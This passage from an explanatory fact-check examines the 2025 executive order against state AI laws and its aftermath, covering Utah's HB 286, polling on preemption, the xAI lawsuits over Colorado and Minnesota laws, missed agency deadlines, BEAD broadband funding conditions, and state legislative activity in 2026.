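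A Utah bill tested the promise two months later. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had introduced HB 286, which would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child protection plans and would protect employees who reported safety problems. A state House committee approved it unanimously, according to *White House AI Policy Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda".

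White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him to drop the bill. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). KUER (2026) reported that Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them. During the House floor debate, the Republican majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

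Fiefia blamed the White House for the bill's failure. The timing supports him, though legislators abandon bills for many reasons. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment specifically on the memo. The official may have meant that the administration objected to the bill's other provisions, which resembled California's SB 53. That distinction would be defensible, but it does not appear in the memo. Republican lawmakers from other states were unconvinced, writing in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah (Mintz, 2026).

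HB 286 is also the kind of bill that some of Trump's allies wanted to protect. It combined child safety with transparency, and the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that supports the order, said a federal framework should distinguish rules on those subjects from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

The episode shows that the White House would oppose a bill containing child protections. But the White House neither sued Utah nor cited a funding condition in the memo, so the episode does not show the order itself being used against such a bill. NPR also described a Pennsylvania Republican's bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm and mentioned no White House objection to it.

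### Do two-thirds of Americans oppose the order?

Haworth cited no poll when she said that the order put Trump at odds with "over two-thirds of Americans". The group's own survey cannot be the source, because Morning Consult began it five days after her statement. The closest match is a May 2025 poll by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 70 per cent of voters, including 68 per cent of Republicans, said that Congress should not bar state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project had supported a Common Sense Media petition campaign that cited the same poll.

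Another possibility is an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll, listed in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, in which 69 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Both polls came before the order, and neither measured opinion of it.

The group's December survey did ask about the order, and support for state laws was lower, at 57 per cent. The Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told voters in the question that Trump's order "restricts states from enacting their own laws", which an executive order cannot do. The group also overstated another result. It announced that 49 per cent of Americans believed Trump was "doing Big Tech's bidding on AI", but the pollster had asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy.

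Other sponsors asked different questions and got quite different majorities. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, also hired Morning Consult and reported broad support for a single national policy. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the same week, contains results that help both sides. Neither the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre that sponsored *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nor Politico, which sponsored *Poll* (2026), had a campaign to promote.

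| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | All respondents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 59% oppose | 50% oppose, 31% support |
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | A single national AI policy | 75% want one | 76% want one |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no | 47% yes, 41% no |
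| Demand Progress, same poll | 1,529 of those voters | A federal minimum that states may exceed, or one national standard | 53% minimum, 34% one standard | 38% minimum, 46% one standard |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | Let states address "local needs", or prohibit state laws to avoid a "patchwork" | 57% let states, 24% prohibit | Not published |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Who should take the lead on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% states | 48% federal, 15% states |
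| Politico, May 2026 | Size not given | Who should set AI regulations? | Harris voters: 51% federal, 27% states | Trump voters: 59% federal, 24% states |

These results are less contradictory than they look, because people can want Washington to take the lead and still object to stopping states from acting, especially while Congress has passed nothing. Most respondents oppose a ban on state laws when a pollster describes it as a ban, but few choose the states when asked who should be in charge. A Fox News poll taken in the days after the signing found voters split almost evenly between the industry itself, state governments and Congress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Haworth's "over two-thirds" overstates opposition to the order, but there is good evidence that a smaller majority favors letting states legislate.

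Her claim that Trump's base is sceptical of AI is better supported. Only 13 per cent of Trump voters told Politico that the federal government should stay out of regulating it. Those who identified with the MAGA movement split evenly, at 42 per cent each, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. In the Annenberg survey, 53 per cent of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But this scepticism does not mean that these voters oppose preemption, and the Demand Progress poll suggests that many would accept it as part of a national standard.

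Republican opinion also depends on where voters live. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and AI policy and asked whether the policy made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Republican-leaning voters in the states Trump won most heavily said they were less likely to vote for Republicans who backed preemption, while those in Democratic states said they were more likely to. Toscano and Stone caution that people predict their own votes unreliably, but the result gives some support to Haworth's claim that the order was bad politics for Republicans.

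## What have the lawsuits, funding threats and state legislatures done since?

In the year since Trump signed the order, the Justice Department has backed two lawsuits against state AI laws, both filed by Elon Musk's company xAI. There is no record of the Commerce Department taking broadband money from any state over an AI law. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

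The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The Department of Justice memo repeats the order's three grounds for suing and names no target.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado on 9 April over SB 24-205, the algorithmic discrimination law that Trump had criticised in the order. The law was due to take effect on 30 June. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

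The department did not rely on interstate commerce or on existing federal regulations, the two specific grounds in the order. The Justice Department (2026) argued instead that Colorado had violated the equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts government discrimination by race or sex. It had two complaints:

- SB 24-205 required companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", where a system with no discriminatory purpose produces worse results for one group. A company can often correct such results only by considering race or sex when it adjusts the system, which is presumably where the department sees the constitutional problem.
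- The law exempted algorithms that discriminate in order to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". On the department's view, Colorado was forbidding some discrimination while permitting other kinds.

This argument fits the order's catch-all ground, "otherwise unlawful", and avoids the Supreme Court precedent that makes commerce clause challenges hard to win. But it would be little use against a law like California's SB 53, which deals with safety protocols, not race or sex.

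Colorado halted enforcement of SB 24-205, and the legislature replaced it with a revised act. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the original as already repealed by July. The administration got much of what it wanted, though it is unclear how much its intervention contributed. Governor Polis had disliked the law from the start, legislators had already postponed it once in 2025, and xAI had sued two weeks before the government joined.

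In June, the Associated Press reported that the White House had "given no indication" of enforcing the order by taking a state to court or withholding money. The story, which ABC News ran as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), seems to conflict with the Colorado intervention. The most likely explanation is that the Justice Department joined a company's lawsuit instead of filing its own. The department's press release quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but mentioned neither the order nor the task force. Axios asked whether the case was part of the work the order required and got no immediate answer. The Associated Press was right that the administration had brought no case of its own under the order, but a reader could easily conclude that it had stayed out of court altogether.

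Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people, with nearly unanimous votes in both chambers. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the Justice Department then cited Trump's order in a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party.

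The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" was broader than the federal one and would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security. The next day, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit, citing Grok's record. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Raw Story, citing NBC News, reported that a judge denied xAI's request to block the law.

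The Minnesota filing supports Haworth's warnings about children more strongly than anything that had happened when she made them. The ban also protects adults, and the arguments Raw Story quoted are about its breadth. But the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, and the department then cited the order against a law that protects both.

No lawsuit that the task force itself started had become public by early December 2026. The Justice Department created a separate AI task force in November. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that the new task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

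### The missed deadlines

The agencies missed all three of the order's 11 March deadlines. More than a month later, none of the three documents had appeared, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, so online claims that the list of onerous state laws was published on 11 March are wrong.

| Task | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Attorney General created it on 9 January |
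| Onerous laws list | 11 March 2026 | No sign that Commerce has published it |
| BEAD funding conditions | 11 March 2026 | Commerce postponed them in March; no sign of them since |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposal issued on 1 July; no final version known |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the list | The 90 days start only when Commerce publishes |
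| Draft law for Congress | None | White House released a four-page framework in March |

The missing list matters most because the BEAD condition depends on it. Until Commerce names any of a state's laws, that state would struggle to show a court that the funding threat had harmed it, so the delay also gives the administration some protection. Axios offered a simpler explanation for the delay, that agencies had little time to write novel policies that could survive in court.

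The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Axios in April that its policy statement would come "very soon". Ten weeks later it released a nine-page proposal, approved 2–0, and took comments until 31 July. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) confirmed that the commission was acting under the order. The FTC argued that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives". Companies could avoid that charge by disclosing their objectives, as Bullock had already pointed out.

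Accounts differ on which Colorado law the commission had in mind. Sequeira said the proposal centred on the repealed law, while PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) identified the revised act as the target. If Sequeira is right, the proposal is mainly a warning to other states. The commission has asked for views on a policy but has not yet adopted one.

### Can Commerce withhold the broadband money?

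The legal outcome is uncertain. States have good arguments under the Constitution and the BEAD statute, but the statute's rules on court review favour the federal government.

Congress may attach conditions to money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but said such conditions must be clear and relate to the purpose of the spending. The connection between a state's AI discrimination law and laying broadband cable is much weaker than the one between a drinking age and road safety. Trump anticipated this objection in the order, which tells Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that will run on them.

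States could also argue that Congress never authorised the condition, since the BEAD statute contains nothing about AI regulation. An agency generally cannot add major new conditions to money that Congress has already promised on other terms. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island used similar reasoning to stop the Transportation Department from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transport grants.

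But the BEAD statute makes the agency's decisions unusually hard to overturn. A challenge must go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the judge must uphold the decision unless it involved something like corruption, fraud, bias or misconduct. Ordinarily, a challenger only has to show that an agency acted unreasonably or unlawfully. A state would probably argue that Congress did not mean to shield unconstitutional conditions. This seems the better argument, but a legislature deciding whether to pass an AI bill could not count on a court agreeing.

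Commerce has delayed the money for every state, whatever its AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, announced on 6 March that it needed more time to review comments. The postponed guidance was to cover how states could spend the remaining $21 billion and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

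Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already told a Senate committee in February that states would keep the money (Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026)). In April he said he hoped to finish the guidance within two months. In a letter published by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), members of Congress set a deadline of 22 June and called the delay unlawful. They argued that the statute requires NTIA to approve one final plan from each state, covering construction and other uses together. On 30 June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised the guidance "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).

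NTIA finished approving all 56 construction plans in August. Its 3 September notice covered only part of the leftover money, letting states run another round of bidding to connect places the first round missed. The agency left other uses to "subsequent guidance". NTIA will also have to identify in that guidance the states that lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

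A New York Law School institute estimated that the new round might use $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. If Commerce attaches no AI condition to that spending, it would have roughly $12 billion to $15 billion left to withhold.

The day after the notice, NTIA said that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On 30 September, six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for more guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A week later, NTIA had not settled which locations qualified for the new round, because it was waiting for coverage data (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*).

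Republican pressure makes the funding threat harder to carry out. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Collins asked in March for another construction round, and that Fischer now wants some of the remaining money for farm technology. In September, Stateside said it was "still unclear" how Commerce would enforce the AI condition.

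### Congress has not passed a replacement

In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach, and to legislate on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. Axios described the four-page document as a list of priorities more than a concrete plan, and expected Republicans to have trouble fitting everything into one bill that could also attract Democrats.

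The Obernolte–Trahan draft in June was a serious attempt at such a bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The companies building the most advanced models would have accepted federal safety duties in return for temporary relief from state ones, whereas the 2025 moratorium offered states' residents no comparable protection.

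Within days, key Democrats and Republicans had harshly criticised the draft, the Associated Press reported. There is no record of either chamber passing it. In late September, 26 attorneys general from both parties were still urging Congress to "immediately establish" a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

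Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. That makes a broad preemption law less likely, though some Democrats, including Trahan, have been willing to negotiate one.

### Did Republican states fall behind?

There is a financial as well as a political argument for Haworth's prediction that Republican states would fall behind while Democratic ones kept legislating. BEAD pays for internet connections where access is poor, so rural states have a lot at stake for their size, and poorer states would find it harder to replace the money from their own taxes. Many such states have Republican governments.

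Democratic states have mostly kept legislating, as she expected. Legislators introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and states enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Sacks's totals at the signing were lower, but he may have counted differently, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two sets of numbers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more bills than in 2025. The industry also describes state regulation as growing. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a technology trade association's survey of the year's laws and noted interest from both parties.

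Democratic states also went further in regulating the most advanced models. After New York enacted the RAISE Act, Illinois legislators passed a bill that borrowed from the California and New York laws and added a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill had become law by October, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

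Colorado, which Democrats run, gave up the best-known AI discrimination law in the country after the federal government joined a lawsuit against it. Haworth had expected Republican states, not Democratic ones, to back down.

There is less evidence that Republican states fell behind. The clearest example is Utah's HB 286, which the state House dropped after the White House objected. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican states more generally to change AI bills it disliked, including by calling legislators. But Republicans sponsored some of the additional bills in 2026, and both Republican-led and Democratic-led states restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children (ABC News). Republican legislators also voted in large numbers for the Illinois and Minnesota laws, which passed almost unanimously.

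Republican states may therefore have held back on rules for AI developers while still acting on chatbots. That would fit both the White House's stated priorities and Haworth's theory. Niparko's national totals do not separate Republican states from Democratic ones, so they cannot show whether the two groups diverged after the order.

Connecting any gap to the order itself is harder still. White House officials stopped or weakened bills by contacting legislators directly, which they could have done without an executive order. Some of the retreat from broad AI laws also began before the order. The Associated Press traced the move towards narrower bills to governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked broader ones as too hard on the industry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, issued one such veto in 2024. The funding threat may have persuaded some legislators not to introduce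 bills, but the counts would not show that effect.
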